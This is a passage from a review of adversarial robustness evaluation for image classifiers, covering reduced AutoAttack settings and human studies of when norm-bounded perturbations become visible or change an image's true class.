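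In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), Wang uses a version of AutoAttack that needs less compute. It leaves out FAB, cuts APGD from 100 steps to 40 and tests only a quarter of the CIFAR images. The paper's robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Wang argues that this doesn't affect comparisons between networks, because he tests them all with the same settings.

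That holds only if the shorter test overstates robustness equally for every network. Wang compares existing adversarially trained networks with versions that have a new final classifier, and reports gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100. The 0.5-point error applies to the existing networks, which are on the leaderboard. It could be larger for the new versions, since Wang acknowledges that their classifier masks gradients. To compensate, Wang also attacks two substitute networks, runs Square Attack and counts the worst result. The larger gains may well hold up in a full test, but the smallest amounts to ten images out of 2,500.

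Croce and Hein's results show that testing every network with the same single attack can badly misrank them. Under APGD with cross-entropy, Zhang and Xu's network has an accuracy of 71.40%, well above the 61.74% of Carmon's. Under AutoAttack the order reverses, with 36.45% for Zhang and Xu's network and 59.53% for Carmon's. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench guards against such mistakes by also listing the best known estimate for each network.

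## Studies of what perturbation sizes mean to people

Attacks usually need larger perturbations to fool adversarially trained classifiers. The protection this gives depends partly on whether people notice larger perturbations more easily, and on whether the altered picture still shows the same thing. For example, if a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, the classifier should change its answer.

### When people notice a change

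Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, showed people three ImageNet pictures and ten patterns of change. Participants strengthened each pattern step by step until they could just see a difference from the original. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 recruits who passed every attention check. If people judged differences by some norm, all patterns on the same picture would become noticeable at about the same size in that norm. The median sizes, on the 0–255 pixel scale, were far apart:

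| Picture and norm | One pattern | Size when noticed | Another pattern | Size when noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda, ℓ1 | FGSM perturbation | 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 |
| Macaw, ℓ2 | PGD perturbation | 1,049 | Every value moved towards mid-grey | 4,402 |
| Cat, ℓ∞ | Rectangle of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 | Square of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 |

Another comparison is evidence against every norm in this family, because they all ignore where a change is. Two patterns each changed 288 red values in the cat picture by equal amounts, so they have the same size in any of these norms. But the median participant noticed the change at 37 levels when it was around the cat's eyes, and only at 62 when it was scattered.

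Among perturbations of the same kind, larger ones are easier to see. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether pictures of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten pictures in five versions, one clean and four with ℓ∞ perturbations of different sizes. The next table compares their answers with AutoAttack's success rates on two ResNet-50 networks for the same bird dataset, calculated over the images that each network classified correctly before the attack.

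| ℓ∞ limit | Success, naturally trained (%) | Success, PGD-trained (%) | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 99.8 | 20 | Mostly missed the change |
| 2/255 | 100 | 36 | Mostly missed it |
| 4/255 | 100 | 61 | Noticed it more often than not |
| 8/255 | 100 | 87 | Noticed it over 80% of the time |

On these birds, adversarial training gave real protection against changes that people miss, but it lowered clean accuracy from 73.7% to 34.6%. The participants knew what to look for and also saw clean versions, so people without a warning would probably notice less.

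### Large ℓ∞ changes on Mądry's MNIST network

Mądry's group held a public contest to attack its PGD-trained MNIST network within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, objected that this rule excludes attacks that change a few pixels a lot but barely alter how the digit looks. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack:

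minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Sharma and Chen used β = 0.01, the value that gave the highest success rate. They made the adversarial examples on three naturally trained networks and tested them on the PGD-trained one, so the success rates measure transfer between networks and are weak evidence about white-box attacks. A higher confidence κ helps the examples transfer. The results below are for untargeted attacks on 1,000 digits, with distances averaged over the successful examples.

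| Attack | Success (%) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, limit 0.8 | 99.9 | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| BIM, limit 0.9 | 99.8 | 199.4 | 10.66 | 0.90 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.1 | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9 | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5 | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6 | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

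In the targeted test, the best success rates were 98.5% for EAD, 92.9% for Carlini–Wagner, 75.1% for BIM and 68.5% for PGD.

Sharma and Chen compared digits perturbed by PGD and by EAD with κ = 10, where both attacks' perturbations had an average ℓ∞ size of 0.8. They judged the EAD digits much less distorted, but did not test this with other people. EAD succeeded on only 39.9% of digits at that setting, presumably the easier ones. At κ = 30 it succeeded on 94.5%, and its mean ℓ1 size was still an eighth of PGD's. Part of that gap arises because Sharma and Chen chose PGD's perturbation limit to maximise its success rate, not to keep the perturbations small.

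Sharma and Chen also tried to train the network against PGD at larger limits. Its clean accuracy was 98.16% at 0.3 but only 11.35% at 0.4. Ones make up 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so the network had evidently learned to call every digit a one. They thought this understandable because such large perturbations are plainly visible. However, certified training produces working MNIST networks at 0.4, so visibility alone can't explain the failure.

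### Equal distances that affect people differently

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether people still recognise what a perturbed image shows. They recruited 399 participants and gave each one 25 images to label from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images from an ordinary attack, and a third saw images made to mislead both people and the network. The attacks targeted Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. People's average accuracy, in percent, was:

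| Dataset and perturbation size | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Made to mislead people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ0 of about 5% of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

For the digits in the last column, a team member edited about 35 pixels by hand. For CIFAR-10, similar attacks produced both kinds of altered image. One kept the image close to the original by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, and the other made it less similar. People's accuracy on the two kinds differed by 32 points in ℓ2 and 43 in ℓ∞, even though both were the same distance from the original in the norm used.

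The CIFAR-10 perturbations were large by current standards. An ℓ2 size of 6 is twelve times the usual limit, and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. The experiment therefore shows that a norm limit can be too loose, but it doesn't show that today's limits are too loose.

Two images can be a large distance apart and still look similar. Sharif and colleagues cite pictures of a dog and a horse that another group had slightly rotated and shifted. The changes fooled a network and had ℓ2 sizes of at least 15.8, but each animal looked much the same as before.

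### Digits that change class within the limit

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the opposite mistake, in which the true label changes but the network's answer doesn't. They call such images invariance-based adversarial examples. For each digit, their program took training images of other classes, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the one nearest to the digit. It then moved the digit towards that image as far as the perturbation limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

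Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Digits whose label changed |
| --- | --- |
| ℓ0, automated (25 pixels in the median success) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then ran the altered digits through a network with certified training, which has a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a perturbation size of 0.4. The proof is correct, but many of the labels it guarantees are wrong for the altered digits. The network gave 96% of the automated examples their original label, as the proof would suggest, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-edited digits.

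Adversarial training also makes a network's labels match people's less often when a perturbation changes the class people see. Among the automatically generated examples at perturbation size 0.3 that had changed class for people, a naturally trained network gave the new label 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did. There were few such images, but the pattern held across norms and defences, and agreement with people fell further as the perturbation limit used in training grew. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement, though networks trained with large limits still matched people's labels less often than the naturally trained one.

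Naturally trained networks can make this mistake too. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes CIFAR-10 images with ℓ2 perturbations of about 16 that look like coloured noise, yet the attacked network still gives them the correct label with nearly full confidence. A pilot with five people supported the claim that people do worse than the network on such images, but five is too few to estimate the gap reliably.

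### CIFAR-10 images at the usual limit

Perturbations can also change people's labels at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a much smaller limit than those used on MNIST. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the network that leads RobustBench's ℓ∞ list, with 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these adversarial images, and the three people then labelled the originals. The three people's average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the adversarial versions.

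The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one of them did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, such as another animal. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

| | All images | Without invalid images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
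| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimates for people assume that they would classify all of the other 7,371 images correctly. Invalid images account for only about 28% of the network's errors. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation, which is close to the human estimate. The match may be partly luck, because there were only three human judges, all from the team.

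The correction may also be too large, because AutoAttack's perturbations usually use most of the limit even when a smaller change would cause an error. For example, the network might have mislabelled some of the 727 images at 4/255, when people could still recognise them.

Images like these seem to come mainly from attacks on adversarially trained networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations found with such networks can strongly disrupt or redirect what people see, unlike those found with ordinary networks. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle perturbations can also influence people's choices. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives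 informal evidence at 8/255. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly called an attacked image of a house a road, as the network had.

Still, adversarially trained networks don't divide images into classes as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks labeled differently. Sixty participants picked between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with them 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while other people's majority choices predicted a participant's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

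The networks' average had to be near 50%, because one network of each pair always agrees with the participant and the other always disagrees. The result shows only that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. A better test used 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

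### Effects on robust accuracy and mean distance

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network keeps the original label under every perturbation within the limit. If a share q of the images can be perturbed within the limit so that people would change the label, a network that always agrees with people can't exceed a robust accuracy of 1 − q. Hand edits within a limit of 0.4 changed the label people gave to 88% of the MNIST digits, so the ceiling there is about 12%. The certified network can reach 87% only by contradicting people. At 0.3 the ceiling is about 74%, give or take 12 points because of the small sample, and Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network scores 88.5% under AutoAttack. Because a network could reach 100% at either limit only by contradicting people, 100% is the wrong goal.

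On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 727 invalid images put the ceiling on robust accuracy near 93%. It could be lower, because AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network, not images that mislead people.

Invalid images distort the mean distance in a different way. Suppose an attack finds distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 3.2 for five images, and the last perturbation turns a cat into a recognisable dog, which the network labels "dog". The mean is 1.0, but it includes a distance at which the network made no mistake. Leaving out that distance gives 0.45, which is also misleading because it excludes the image on which the network did best. If 3.2 is the smallest change that alters the network's label, causing a real mistake on that image must take a larger one. Invalid images can therefore make an adversarially trained network look less robust than it is. Neither measure counts the cases in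 which the network should have changed its label and didn't.

### The case for keeping norms

These problems mostly disappear at small perturbation limits. If a change of 1/255 makes a network mislabel a bird and people can't see the change, the network is wrong regardless of how well the norm matches human perception. Naturally and adversarially trained networks still differ clearly under attack at limits this small.

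Norms are also exact and quick to compute. Anyone can measure a perturbation from the original and perturbed images and get the same number years later, whereas judgments vary between panels of people. An ℓ∞ limit is easy to build into attacks and verifiers.

The alternatives also have faults. Sharif and colleagues show pictures of two different animals with an SSIM (structural similarity) of 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it have an SSIM of only 0.77. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between people's judgements of adversarial images and LPIPS, a distance based on a network's internal features. But Sen and colleagues found that a distance of this general kind also failed their test. Of the measures they tried, another norm, with p = 3, matched people's judgements best.

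A perfect replacement is probably out of reach. Tramèr and colleagues considered a distance under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes. Anyone with such a distance and one labelled example per class could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest example, so building the distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

When an attack has no norm limit, researchers need people to check whether its changes are visible. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six such attacks, three that alter colours and three that use diffusion models. They collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 participants and found that none of the attacks produced imperceptible changes. Running a study of that size for every new attack would be expensive. It is cheaper to run one study to choose a limit for a given dataset and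 kind of perturbation, and then compare attacks and networks within that limit.
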